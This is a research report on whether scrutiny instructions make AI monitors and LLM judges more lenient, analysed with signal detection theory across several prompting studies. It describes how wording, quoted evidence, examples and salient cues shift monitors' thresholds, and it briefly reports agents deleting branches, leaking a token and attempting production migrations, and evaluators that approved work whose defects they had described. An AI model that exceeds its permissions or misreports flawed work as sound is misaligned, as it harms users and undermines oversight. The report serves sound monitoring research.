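# When Instructing an AI Monitor to Look for Flaws Makes It More Lenient

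## The claim, and how a monitor's leniency is measured

An AI monitor is a model that reads another model's output or actions and reports whether something is wrong. It is a type of judge, which is a model that grades outputs, but a monitor looks specifically for flaws or misconduct. Developers often tell the monitor in its prompt to be strict, sceptical or thorough, or to look for flaws. This report calls such a sentence a scrutiny instruction. The hypothesis is that a scrutiny instruction can make the monitor pass flawed work that it would otherwise have caught.

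The idea comes from psychology. Some psychologists hold that people behave worse after doing a good deed or being reminded of one, an effect called moral licensing. Critics of checklists make a related complaint, that people tick boxes instead of paying attention. Whether anything similar happens in language models is an open question. Most of the relevant experiments tested only something close to the claim, and several of them suggest the opposite.

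### Where monitors work, and why developers tell them to be strict

Monitors already check the actions of some coding agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which model-based classifiers handle the approvals that a user would otherwise give by hand. Anthropic explained the need for this mode with examples from an internal incident log: agents had deleted remote git branches after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal compute cluster, and attempted migrations against a production database. In August 2026, the company made auto mode the default on four of its subscription plans. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a classifier now checks every tool call (a command or request the agent issues) in this mode.

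*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how other organisations use the same arrangement for code review, content moderation and compliance checks. They use it because models produce work far faster than people can check it.

In *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a test collection for monitors, the monitor receives a task and another model's solution, sometimes with the reasoning behind it, and returns a true-or-false verdict on whether the solution contains misbehaviour. The basic prompt opens with a scrutiny instruction: "You are a rigorous safety auditor and behavioral judge." Chen and colleagues told their monitors that they were independent quality-control reviewers and that the assistant was sometimes wrong, and told them to verify its claims against the evidence.

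Developers have a practical reason to write such sentences. In a March 2026 engineering post, Anthropic described a system in which one agent built web applications and a second agent, the evaluator, clicked through the running product and graded it. In early runs the evaluator was too lenient. It found real problems, reasoned that they did not matter, and approved the work. It also tested superficially and missed subtler bugs. The engineer read the evaluator's logs, looked for verdicts that differed from their own, and revised the prompt over several rounds until the grading seemed reasonable. Making a separate evaluator sceptical was much easier than making the building agent critical of its own work.

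That account is one engineer's experience, judged by the engineer's own standard and reported without error rates. The revisions also addressed specific lapses, so a bare instruction to "be sceptical" may have contributed little to the improvement. Still, the account explains the habit, and it goes against the hypothesis because more demanding prompts seem to have made a lenient evaluator less lenient.

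### Three claims in one

"Telling a monitor to be strict makes it lenient" can mean three things, and evidence for one of them does little for the others.

On the narrowest reading of the claim, the instruction alone makes the monitor more lenient. A monitor that starts with an empty context and is told to "be rigorous" would then need stronger evidence before it reports a flaw. To test this, the monitor must judge the same items with and without the instruction, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. The items must include both flawed and sound ones, as the arithmetic below shows.

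According to the completed-check reading, a monitor that has finished auditing one item is more lenient toward the next, much as a person might be after a good deed. A prior audit is a completed check of a different item that is still in the monitor's context when it judges the current one. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, tested a version of this by placing a finished audit and repair before a new item. Because any earlier conversation might change a verdict, their comparison condition used an equally long exchange about something other than auditing. This kind of result doesn't show whether the word "strict" in a prompt has any effect.

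On the human reading, human overseers become more lenient because they know the monitor has been told to be strict, and so they check less. The danger is false reassurance, where the fact that an item was checked makes people more confident in it than the check justifies. This can happen even though the monitor itself may have improved. Suppose the monitor passes 20% of flawed items and a human reviewer catches half of those, so 10% of flawed items get through. A new instruction cuts the monitor's misses to 10%, but the reviewer hears about it and stops checking, so 10% still get through. Detecting this problem requires observing the reviewer, because measurements of the monitor would show only the improvement.

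### From error rates to a threshold

A monitor flags an item by reporting it as flawed. The detection rate, H, is the share of flawed items that the monitor flags, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of sound items that it flags. The miss rate is one minus the detection rate. Yang and colleagues define misses and false alarms in the same way. To measure both, they pair each of their 1,505 examples of misbehaviour with a benign response to the same kind of task.

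These rates can change because the monitor gets better or worse at telling flawed items from sound ones, or because it becomes more or less ready to flag any item. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. Psychologists developed the theory to study perception, but it applies to any judgement based on noisy evidence. Examples in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science include medical tests and verdicts on defendants.

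In the theory, every item yields some amount of evidence for a flaw. Flawed items yield more on average than unflawed ones, but the two groups overlap. The monitor flags an item when the evidence exceeds a threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to when a language model should act, describes two quantities. Discrimination, written d', is the distance between the two distributions of evidence in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the distributions.

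Both follow from H and F if the two distributions are normal and equally wide. Put the midpoint at zero, so that flawed items centre on +d'/2 and sound items on −d'/2, each with a standard deviation of one. Let z be the inverse of the normal distribution function, which turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations: z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.90) is 1.28. Then z(H) = d'/2 − c and z(F) = −d'/2 − c. Subtracting one equation from the other gives d', and adding them gives the criterion:

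d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

A higher c means that the monitor needs more evidence before it flags an item, so it is more lenient. Signal-detection writers call a high criterion "conservative" because the observer is slow to say that a signal is present, but Mazaheri and Mazaheri point out that raising the criterion makes the monitor more lenient toward the audited work. In this report, "lenient" always means less ready to flag the same item. The term is not a criticism, since a monitor that flags too much may improve by becoming more lenient.

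### A worked example

For example, a hypothetical monitor with a detection rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.20 has a d' of 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12 and a c of −0.22. After a change to the prompt, its detection rate falls to 0.80 and its false-alarm rate to 0.10. Its d' is still 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12, but its c has risen to +0.22. The monitor separates flawed from sound items as well as before, and the only change is a higher threshold for flagging them.

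Suppose the monitor reviews 10,000 items, of which 1% are flawed, a plausible rate where misconduct is rare. With the new prompt, misses double from 10 to 20 and false alarms fall from 1,980 to 990. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, rises from 80.1% to 89.9%, so anyone looking only at accuracy would conclude that the new prompt had improved the monitor.

The false-alarm rate alone doesn't help either. The table compares the original monitor with three others, all invented and all with a false-alarm rate of 0.10.

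| Monitor | H | F | d' | c | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.20 | 2.12 | −0.22 | 10 | 1,980 | 80.1% |
| More lenient, equally discriminating | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2.12 | +0.22 | 20 | 990 | 89.9% |
| More discriminating, about as strict | 0.96 | 0.10 | 3.03 | −0.23 | 4 | 990 | 90.1% |
| More lenient and less discriminating | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.53 | +0.51 | 40 | 990 | 89.7% |

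The last three monitors have the same false-alarm rate and almost the same accuracy, but one misses ten times as many flawed items as another. Mazaheri and Mazaheri's main measure was the false-alarm rate on 929 correct mathematical solutions, but for this reason they added 929 faulty ones and computed d' and c from both sets.

Accuracy is a misleading measure of leniency because whether a lenient shift raises or lowers it depends on the share of flawed items. On a test set with 90% flawed items, the same shift (from the first row to the second) would lower accuracy from 89% to 81%. On an even split, accuracy would stay at 85%. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of how a vision-language model assesses damaged buildings, describes a similar problem with stricter models. When a benchmark contains many cases in the "Red" damage category, a greater readiness to answer "Red" can raise accuracy while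 discrimination stays flat or worsens. To separate readiness from discrimination, the study reports a pure criterion shift only when c moves by more than 0.10 and d' by no more than 0.10.

Chen and colleagues found this pattern in real monitors, whose thresholds became stricter. They asked five models to accept or reject recommendations, and varied the accompanying account of how the assistant had checked its work while keeping the recommendation and the evidence the same. Pooled accuracy fell from 0.80 with no account to 0.70 with a detailed one, and the false-alarm rate rose from 0.39 to 0.60. Discrimination did not fall (it went from 2.42 to 2.66), but the threshold c moved from −0.94 to −1.59. Judged by accuracy alone, the monitors would have seemed less able, when they had become more suspicious.

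Whether moving the threshold is good or bad depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Chen and colleagues weight the miss rate by the harm of a miss and the false-alarm rate by the harm of a false alarm. In their data, with flawed and sound work in equal numbers, the stricter setting was better only if a miss was at least about fifteen times as harmful as a false alarm. In the invented example, leniency adds 10 misses and removes 990 false alarms, so it is better unless one miss is more harmful than 99 false alarms. Leniency is surely better for a monitor that looks for clumsy prose, but it may not be for one that guards a production database.

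### How far the measures can be trusted

The function z is infinite at 0 and 1, so a monitor that catches every flaw has no finite d'. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) describes the usual correction, which adds half a case to the number of flags and one case to the number of items. A monitor that catches 50 of 50 flawed items then gets a detection rate of 50.5/51, or 0.990 (z = 2.33), and one that catches 500 of 500 gets 0.999 (z = 3.09). The second monitor appears to discriminate better by 0.76 only because its test was longer. Chen and colleagues' figures are vulnerable to this problem, since their monitors caught 99% to 100% of planted errors throughout. The rise in false alarms is solid, but a loss of discrimination would be hard to detect with errors that easy to catch.

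The estimate of d' is also less precise than that of c. Because c is half the sum of two z-scores and d' is their difference, the sampling error of d' is twice that of c when flawed and sound items come from independent samples. Mazaheri and Mazaheri rightly conclude that an experiment that finds a change in c but none in d' may have been too small to detect a change in d'.

*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) is a pre-registered test of whether language models fit the theory. Three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, two of them tuned to follow instructions, each answered 8,000 factual questions at each of seven temperatures, for 168,000 trials in all. Temperature sets how random a model's choice of words is. The evidence variable was the average log-probability that the model gave to the words of its own answer, and the signal was a correct answer. This is a measurement scheme and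 doesn't imply anything about how the models work inside.

Cacioli had predicted that temperature would act like a change of payoffs in a human experiment, shifting the criterion without affecting discrimination, but it shifted both. His explanation is that a person sees the same stimulus whatever the threshold, whereas a model at a higher temperature may write a different answer, which changes what is being judged. On one question set, the untuned model's accuracy fell from 59.2% to 33.6% between the lowest and highest temperatures, while the separation between its right and wrong answers grew. A similar complication probably affects monitors that reason before giving a verdict, because a scrutiny instruction can change the reasoning they write, and the verdict rests partly on that reasoning.

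The equal-width assumption also failed. In all 42 conditions, the evidence for correct answers was more spread out than the evidence for wrong ones. The ratio of the two spreads, estimated from the slope of the detection curve, ranged from 0.52 to 0.84, whereas the simple theory requires 1. Unequal spreads can make a monitor that has only become more lenient look more discriminating. Suppose the invented monitor had a ratio of 0.6, with the greater spread among flawed items. Raising its threshold until the false-alarm rate fell from 0.20 to 0.10 would leave the detection rate at about 0.85, and d' calculated with the simple formula would rise from 2.12 to 2.30. Collecting confidence ratings instead of bare verdicts avoids this problem, because each level of confidence acts as a separate threshold and together they trace the whole curve.

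Cacioli tested models from two families, all small by current standards, and had them answer questions rather than audit another model's work. His scoring program also marked many correct answers wrong (30.1%, according to a human check). He argues that this lowers scores in every condition alike, so it affects comparisons between conditions less than the absolute scores.

The closest he came to a scrutiny instruction was a side experiment in which he gave the two instruction-tuned models system prompts that encouraged either bold or cautious answering. The criterion, c, showed no graded shift. The cautious prompt made the models decline 8.0% and 10.6% of questions, moved c by at most 0.11, and reduced discrimination by 0.11 to 0.25, which suggests that a prompt can disturb the judgement itself.

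Gupta and Tanwisuth found a more consistent pattern in 13 models, including three frontier systems tested on only 28 to 30 requests each. They varied an assistant's system prompt and recorded which harmful and harmless requests it refused. The average criterion was 0.30 with prompts that stressed refusing and 0.55 with prompts that stressed answering, and the difference was in the same direction in every model. Prompts had smaller and less consistent effects on discrimination. This study is larger and newer, so it deserves more weight on what prompts usually do, and it suggests that a scrutiny instruction is more likely to change a monitor's criterion than its discrimination. But an assistant that refuses a request is choosing its own next action, while a monitor is reporting on another model's, so the direction and size of the shift in monitors need to be tested separately.

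## What happens when a monitor is told to be strict

Four studies compared a model's judgements of the same items with and without stricter wording in the prompt, but none reported separate miss and false-alarm rates. Two other studies reported both rates, but they changed what the monitor had to write (quoted evidence, an explanation, a corrected version) rather than how strict it was told to be. In most of these experiments, the monitors either became stricter or hardly changed.

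### One added sentence

The cleanest comparison was a preliminary step in an experiment on how a completed audit affects the next one. Mazaheri and Mazaheri first needed to know which models' false-alarm rates respond to framing at all. They had five candidate models check mathematical solutions that human annotators had marked correct at every step, so every flag was a false alarm. They added one sentence to the request, which was either a plain restatement or a push, as strong as possible, for strictness or for leniency. They then compared each change with the random variation they had measured for that model.

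On Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, the strictness sentence raised the false-alarm rate by 12.28 percentage points, and the plain restatement raised it by 6.78 points. More than half of the increase may therefore come from adding any sentence of this kind, and about 5.5 points from the strictness itself. The leniency sentence lowered the rate by 1.76 points, too little to distinguish from no change.

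Two Gemma models responded to none of the three sentences. The other two candidates responded to the leniency sentence, which lowered the false-alarm rate by 4.07 points on Qwen3.6-27B and 13.93 points on Ministral-3-14B. The paper reports no strictness figure for either. Ministral's rate had far more room to fall, since its baseline in the main experiment was 69.1%, against 23.2% for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

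The leniency sentence included two claims, that solutions of this kind very rarely contain subtle errors and that reviewers are criticized much more for a needless flag than for a miss. A monitor that accepted both would be right to require more evidence before flagging anything. The system prompt described the model as a "careful" auditor in every condition, so the screen measured the effect of extra strictness on a monitor that already had a mild scrutiny instruction.

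The screen contained only sound items, so it didn't measure misses. The main experiment's baseline rates give some idea of what is plausible. At baseline, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B flagged 90.1% of faulty solutions and 23.2% of correct ones, which gives a d' of 2.02. If the strictness sentence raised the false-alarm rate to 35.5% and left discrimination unchanged, the detection rate would rise to about 95%, and the monitor would miss half as many errors. For misses to increase, the sentence would have to lower d' by more than 0.36. Cacioli's cautious prompt lowered it by at most 0.25 in a different task, so more misses seem possible but unlikely here.

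### Judges that already have the answer

Another experiment found almost no effect on its best judges. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested whether models of up to 14 billion parameters can replace large ones as judges. One part of the study gave five judges six personas, which are system prompts that assign the model a role. The strict persona was a highly critical academic reviewer who penalises vagueness and missing steps and lowers the score when uncertain. The lenient persona was a supportive teacher who gives partial credit.

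With each persona, a judge marked 64,824 answers as correct or incorrect. Qwen2.5-32B and LLaMA-3.1-8B had written these answers to questions in mathematics, science and general reasoning. LLaMA-3.1-8B was also one of the five judges. The judge either replied within 10 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) or could use up to 8,192 tokens to reason first.

With short replies, Qwen3-14B's accuracy stayed between 89.32% and 89.40% across all six personas, and Phi-4's varied by 0.55 points. The strict persona changed accuracy by less than 0.3 points in six of the ten combinations of judge and reply length.

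Laddha and colleagues take this as a sign that good judges have a stable standard of correctness that surface framing doesn't change, but there is a simpler explanation. The prompt contained the correct answer and told the judge to compare the student's final answer with it, ignoring the reasoning steps. The strict persona penalises vague wording and missing steps, neither of which affected the verdict, so it had little to change. A monitor that reads an agent's actions usually has no answer key, and its verdict depends much more on how it weighs doubtful evidence.

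The persona results are accuracies, which can hide a rise in detections that is offset by a rise in false alarms. About two-thirds of the answers in the experiment were correct and the rest were flawed, so a stricter judge would keep the same accuracy if its detection rate rose by twice as many percentage points as its false-alarm rate. The two changes are unlikely to have cancelled out for all six personas, but they might have for the strict one.

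Weaker judges did shift their threshold in the instructed direction, but they shifted it too far. When Phi-4-mini reasoned at length under the strict persona, its accuracy fell from 87.61% to 75.70% because it rejected correct answers. When LLaMA-3.1-8B replied briefly under the lenient persona, its accuracy fell from 86.79% to 76.59% because it accepted wrong answers that came with plausible reasoning.

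The paper suggests that a persona can influence the verdict more when the model reasons at greater length. This fits the results for Phi-4-mini, whose accuracy varied by 1.06 points across personas with short replies and by 11.74 with long ones. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 also varied more with longer reasoning, but Qwen3-4B and LLaMA-3.1-8B varied less, so length alone doesn't explain which models are susceptible.

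### Strict and lenient scoring

Many judges give a score instead of a flag. In *Beyond Consensus*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) had six models score 600 Korean essays and 700 English news summaries from 1 to 5, and compared the scores with those of human raters. One condition used an ordinary prompt, and another gave the judge a strict role, telling it to assume that the text had flaws and to give high scores only on clear evidence of quality. For essays, the strict prompt also capped the score at 3 on any criterion for which the judge found no specific evidence. These prompts changed the burden of proof and part of the scoring rule, so they are much stronger than only telling a judge to be strict.

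They lowered the scores, as intended. The average fell from 3.35 to 2.73 for essays and from 3.94 to 3.67 for summaries. The judges' ranking of the texts barely changed. Its correlation with the human ranking went from 0.504 to 0.499 for essays and from 0.458 to 0.447 for summaries, and neither difference was statistically significant. This looks like a shift in threshold with little change in discrimination, but that is only an analogy, since the texts were not divided into flawed and sound ones and the study has no miss or false-alarm rates.

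The strict judges were less accurate because the ordinary judges were already harsher than people. Human raters averaged 3.49 on the essays and 4.29 on the summaries. With the strict role, the typical gap from the human score (root-mean-square error) grew from 0.64 to 0.97 on essays and from 0.68 to 0.88 on summaries. It grew in 11 of the 12 pairings of model and task. Anthropic reports that stricter prompts helped its web-application evaluator because it had started out too lenient. A strict prompt can therefore make a judge more or less accurate, depending on how harsh the judge already is.

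Song and colleagues also tested a lenient role and concluded that it had only about a tenth of the strict role's effect. That comparison is misleading because it measures both roles from the human average, from which the lenient role differed by +0.09 on essays and −0.06 on summaries. The relevant baseline for a prompt's effect is the ordinary judge. Compared with that judge, the lenient role raised scores by about 0.23 on essays and 0.29 on summaries, while the strict role lowered them by 0.61 and 0.26. The strict role had the larger effect on essays, but the two roles had about equally strong effects on summaries.

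The ordinary prompt for summaries, unlike the one for essays, already described the judge as "strict and consistent". This may account for some of the difference, because a further instruction to be strict might then have less effect. The two tasks also differ in language, genre and rubric, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of that phrase.

In another condition, a strict judge and a lenient one exchanged scores and reasons for four rounds. Their final scores averaged 2.90 for essays and 3.83 for summaries, lower than the averages of about 3.15 and 3.95 from the scores they gave when working alone. The lenient judge conceded more than the strict one.

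A smaller test had a similar result. In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, published on a University of Idaho site, Overton wanted to compare explanations that four models had produced in a sentiment-analysis project. He had GPT-OSS-120B rate the explanations for a sample of 400 observations on nine criteria, such as coherence and factuality. The ratings were generous, with many close to the maximum of 5. He then added three lines to the prompt, asking for an extremely harsh but fair evaluator, reminding the model to respond as a harsh critic, and telling it to check at the end that it had been harsh and change its answer if necessary.

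Of the 36 average ratings (nine criteria for each of four models), 33 fell and none rose. The three that stayed the same were all relevance ratings of 5.00. Most changes were modest. For example, the average coherence rating for Command A's explanations fell from 4.89 to 4.50. The drop was larger when the judge rated its own model's explanations, whose average coherence rating fell from 4.86 to 3.63.

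The first version of the prompt already included an instruction that evaluations "should be very critical", though the same sentence warned against finding fault where there was none. That version produced the generous ratings. Overton did not try the prompt without that sentence, so the instruction may have had some effect, but it clearly didn't make the judge demanding. The harsh version repeated the instruction in three places and added a final review, so it differed in more than wording.

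Overton noted that the harsh ratings were more spread out, and an editor's note on the page describes this as sharper distinctions between good and mediocre work, but the ratings give little support for that. He had included Command A as the best model on the underlying task and Gemma 3 as a weak one. The harsh prompt widened the gap between them on coherence from 0.05 to 0.19, but changed it by 0.05 or less on every other criterion. There were no correct ratings to compare against, so the wider spread could just as well be noise. The test shows that harsh wording lowers this judge's scores, but not whether the judge found more real faults.

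### Asking for evidence, explanations or fixes

Developers also try to make monitors careful by demanding more of them. Yang and colleagues tested this with AutoMonitor-Bench, whose 3,010 samples cover three categories of misbehaviour: safety and permission violations, answers biased by a misleading hint, and specification gaming, in which a model exploits a loophole instead of doing the task as intended. They ran 22 models as monitors and measured misses and false alarms.

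Every monitor that received the direct prompt was told to be "rigorous", so the benchmark can't show what happens without a scrutiny instruction. But the instruction did little to set a common threshold for flagging. Miss rates in the main evaluation ranged from under 10% to about 70%. Models with fewer misses tended to have more false alarms (the correlation was −0.54), which suggests that some of the variation comes from how readily the models flag.

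Four of the monitors were tested with three prompts. With the direct prompt, the monitor had to give only a verdict. With the evidence prompt, it also had to give the category and severity of any misbehaviour, along with exact quotations. The few-shot prompt kept the direct prompt's strict opening and added several labelled examples of benign and bad behaviour. The table gives the overall miss and false-alarm rates, with d' and c calculated from them using the formulas above.

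| Monitor | Prompt | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Direct | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.83 | +0.05 |
| | Evidence | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.67 | −0.34 |
| | Few-shot | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.97 | −0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Direct | 0.17 | 0.41 | 1.18 | −0.36 |
| | Evidence | 0.13 | 0.53 | 1.05 | −0.60 |
| | Few-shot | 0.22 | 0.35 | 1.16 | −0.19 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | Direct | 0.15 | 0.36 | 1.39 | −0.34 |
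| | Evidence | 0.07 | 0.58 | 1.27 | −0.84 |
| | Few-shot | 0.11 | 0.46 | 1.33 | −0.56 |
| Qwen3-14B | Direct | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.80 | −0.12 |
| | Evidence | 0.20 | 0.36 | 1.20 | −0.24 |
| | Few-shot | 0.30 | 0.29 | 1.08 | +0.01 |

The evidence prompt made all four monitors stricter. This is surprising, because it instructed them to be "conservative" and to report no misbehaviour if the evidence was insufficient, which should have made them flag less. Three of the four produced many more false alarms, and only Qwen3-14B clearly became better at telling bad behaviour from good. Yang and colleagues suggest that requiring quotations encourages a monitor to read too much into any suspicious text it can quote. The prompt may also have widened the definition of misbehaviour, since it asked for any feature that could reduce safety and included "minor" as a severity level. It changed so many things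 at once that we can't tell from the table which of them mattered.

Contrary to the overall figures, the evidence prompt made DeepSeek-V3 more lenient on answers biased by a misleading hint. Its miss rate rose from 0.33 to 0.37, and its false-alarm rate fell from 0.21 to 0.15. A biased answer may contain no single passage that proves the bias, so a monitor that must quote its evidence could reasonably let the answer pass. However, the other three monitors missed fewer of these cases with the evidence prompt.

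Few-shot examples made GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash stricter, but they made DeepSeek-V3 more lenient, and its miss rate rose from 17% to 22%. Qwen3-14B missed as much as before and raised fewer false alarms. Examples of acceptable work can teach a monitor what to let through, even when the prompt opens by telling it to be strict.

In code review, a request for explanations and fixes had a larger effect. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models pairs of correct and buggy programs from three benchmarks and asked whether each program met its requirement. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, a second also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for an explanation and a corrected program if the answer was no. None of them asked the model to be strict. The study measured both flawed and sound items. (Its "false negatives" are correct programs that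 a model rejected, which are false alarms in the terms used here.)

GPT-4o changed the most. On the HumanEval benchmark, it rejected 26.2% of the correct programs with the shortest prompt and 73.2% with the longest. On MBPP, the figure rose from 35.9% to 87.9%. With the longest prompt, it accepted no buggy programs on either benchmark. This meant 4 fewer misses but 77 more false alarms on HumanEval, and 19 fewer misses but 267 more false alarms on MBPP. Few development teams would accept 14 to 19 false alarms for each miss avoided unless a bug was very damaging.

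The other models moved in the same direction, mostly by smaller amounts. The longest prompt produced more false alarms than the shortest for all five models on all three benchmarks. For instance, Claude Sonnet 4.5's false alarm rate on HumanEval rose from 26.2% to 36.0%, while its miss rate fell from 2.4% to 0.6%.

The prompts asked for the verdict first and the explanation afterwards. If the models kept to that order, the explanation came too late to influence the verdict, so the request itself must have lowered the threshold for rejecting code. Perhaps ending a prompt with a request for a repair implies that something is broken. When the models explained why they had rejected correct code, they claimed a fault in the program's logic in 48.2% of cases, often without a counterexample. In another 14.1%, they relied on a requirement that the task had never stated.

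One model, Mistral-Small, became more lenient when Jin and Chen asked it for an explanation but no fix. On HumanEval, its miss rate rose from 6.7% to 14.6% and its false-alarm rate fell from 35.9% to 31.1%. On MBPP, it also missed more flaws and rejected correct code less often. On QuixBugs, a set of only 40 pairs, misses stayed at 40% while false alarms fell. Asking for a fix as well made the model stricter than it was with the shortest prompt. Asking for an explanation is supposed to make a reviewer more careful, so the increased leniency comes fairly close to the pattern in the hypothesis.

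The explanations also show a type of leniency in which the monitor notices a problem and approves the program anyway. Gemini 2.0 Flash contradicted itself 147 times, and in 88% of those cases it approved the program while describing defects in it, much as Anthropic's evaluator had done. GPT-4o contradicted itself 61 times, but in 93% of those cases it rejected a program that its explanation supported.

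### No clean reversal

No study cleanly shows that adding a strictness instruction makes a monitor less ready to flag the same items. In the four studies that varied strictness, the instruction worked as intended on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on Song and colleagues' six judges on average, on Overton's judge, and on Phi-4-mini when it reasoned at length. It had little or no effect on the two Gemma models, or on Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 when they were given the correct answer. For several other small judges, accuracy also changed, so it is unclear whether they became stricter or more lenient.

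This evidence weighs against the hypothesis, but none of the four studies compared how many flawed items a monitor missed with and without the strictness instruction, which is the comparison that matters most for safety. They measured false alarms on sound work, overall accuracy, or scores. More false alarms and lower scores usually go with fewer misses, but a monitor that flags more trivial faults could in principle still miss the serious ones. The judges were also mostly small or mid-sized models, much less capable than the systems that now do the most demanding agent work.

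The shifts toward leniency came from changes in what the monitor had to produce or read. Mistral-Small became more lenient when it had to give an explanation, and DeepSeek-V3 did when quotations or labelled examples were added. These shifts were limited to particular models and, in one case, to a single kind of misbehaviour. If scrutiny instructions do backfire, the cause is more likely to be what a particular wording asks the monitor to do than strictness itself.

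## Instructions whose wording works against them

A sentence meant to make a monitor careful can also draw its attention to a particular cue, determine whether "yes" means pass or fail, or tell it what will follow from its verdict. Researchers have tested each of these side effects, mostly in judges or question-answering models, and some wordings moved answers in the wrong direction. None of the experiments simply added "be strict" to a monitor's prompt, so their results are relevant to the hypothesis only when a scrutiny instruction has the same side effect.

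### Drawing attention to a cue

A developer worried that an agent's output might mislead the monitor could tell the monitor to watch for misleading material. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tried a similar instruction on models answering multiple-choice questions. Each question contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a tag marking option B as verified, or a remark that a user who is usually correct believes the answer is B. In one version of the system prompt, Mehta told the model to check the question for hints, state what it noticed, and say whether it would follow or ignore the hint.

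In an experiment with 660 trials, the models chose the hinted answer 29.5% of the time with an ordinary prompt and 53.2% of the time with this instruction, while their accuracy fell from 43.6% to 27.7%. Mehta suggests that engaging with a hint makes it more salient, which gives it more weight in the model's reasoning. The experiment didn't test that explanation. Another possible explanation is that the prompt didn't include a warning that the hints might be wrong, and that asking whether the model would "follow or ignore" them made following seem like a reasonable choice.

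The size of the effect is uncertain. Mehta did not match the questions across conditions, so one condition may have had harder questions than another. Even with the ordinary prompt, about 27% of answers were neither correct nor the hinted option, which is a lot for frontier models on this test and raises some doubt about the scoring. If the scoring program sometimes counted a letter as the model's answer when the model had mentioned it only to reject it, the instruction would seem to increase hint-following because it made models discuss the hints.

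Mehta's result for questions without hints is even weaker. Models given the instruction appeared to report hints in 68.2% of 220 trials, but the program detected reports by searching for words such as "hint", "notice" and "metadata", so it could have counted a reply saying there were no hints as a report of one.

Mehta also told some models that their reasoning was being monitored and logged. These models mentioned the hints in 21.8% of trials, compared with 20.7% without the notice, a difference that was not statistically significant. The notice also had no clear effect on whether models followed the hints. In the smaller experiment, they followed 35.0% of hints with the notice and 29.5% without it, a gap that could easily be chance with about 220 trials in each condition.

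A monitor faces a similar situation when an agent's transcript contains a claim such as "all tests pass" or "a reviewer approved this change". If an instruction to look for such claims made the monitor rely on them more, the monitor would miss more flaws. Relying more on a claim that the work is faulty would have the opposite effect. Making a cue more salient could therefore make the monitor more lenient or stricter, depending on whether the cue suggests that the work is sound or faulty.

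Instructions to scrutinize usually suggest that there are flaws, and naming flaws made a real AI judge stricter. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the records of failed agent runs, tools for inspecting the results, and a list of seven or nine types of error to mark as present or absent. When they added a sentence to the system prompt saying that an expert had found all the listed errors in the run, the judge marked 65% of the types it had previously left unmarked. When the sentence instead said that the expert's pre-screening had flagged the errors and that they should be verified, the judge marked 22%.

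The request to verify was therefore much less suggestive than the assertion, but it still made the judge report more errors. The request also said that an expert had flagged something, so it wasn't neutral. There was no answer key for individual error types, so we can't tell how many of the extra reports were false.

In a separate test with known outcomes, Brown and colleagues gave four judges false notes about whether a run had succeeded. On four of five datasets, the judges abandoned correct verdicts more often when the note claimed failure than when it claimed success. On one of these, a set of database tasks, the rates were 61% and 34%. This result makes it less likely that a prompt hinting at flaws would make a judge more lenient.

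Psychologists have found that people who try not to think of a white bear have more trouble keeping it out of mind, and some researchers explain the effects of salience by analogy with this finding. Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, report a similar rebound in language models told not to mention a concept. The rebound was stronger when more text followed the instruction. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) offers the same explanation for why telling a model not to reveal an answer seemed to tie its reasoning more closely to that answer.

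The analogy may be weaker than it looks. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026), a concept that a model was told to suppress was easier to recover from the model's internal representations than an absent concept, but harder to recover than one the prompt only mentioned. A monitor usually reads the misleading cue in the item anyway, so on this evidence, telling it to disregard the cue shouldn't make the cue more prominent.

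### Whether "yes" means pass or fail

A prompt can ask whether an item is flawed or whether it is free of flaws. A consistent judge should give opposite answers to the two questions. In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) put pairs of opposite questions to 14 judges on four tasks. The judges checked 1,000 answers for truthfulness, 1,000 texts for toxicity and 1,000 sentences for grammar. For jailbreak detection, they checked whether 300 responses to harmful requests gave guidance that someone could act on.

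Every judge contradicted itself on some items. The table gives the percentage of contradictions for eight of the judges. The last column shows how many percentage points each judge's overall share of "yes" answers was above or below 50%.

| Judge | Truthfulness | Jailbreak | Toxicity | Grammar | Average | Leaning toward "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 6.1 | 6.7 | 3.2 | 6.8 | 5.7 | −0.8 |
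| GPT-5 | 5.6 | 10.7 | 2.1 | 4.7 | 5.8 | −1.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 9.3 | 11.0 | 4.8 | 2.9 | 7.0 | +2.2 |
| GPT-4o | 8.5 | 10.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 | 7.6 | −0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 7.4 | 7.9 | +2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7 | 41.1 | 7.4 | 22.6 | 23.7 | +2.2 |
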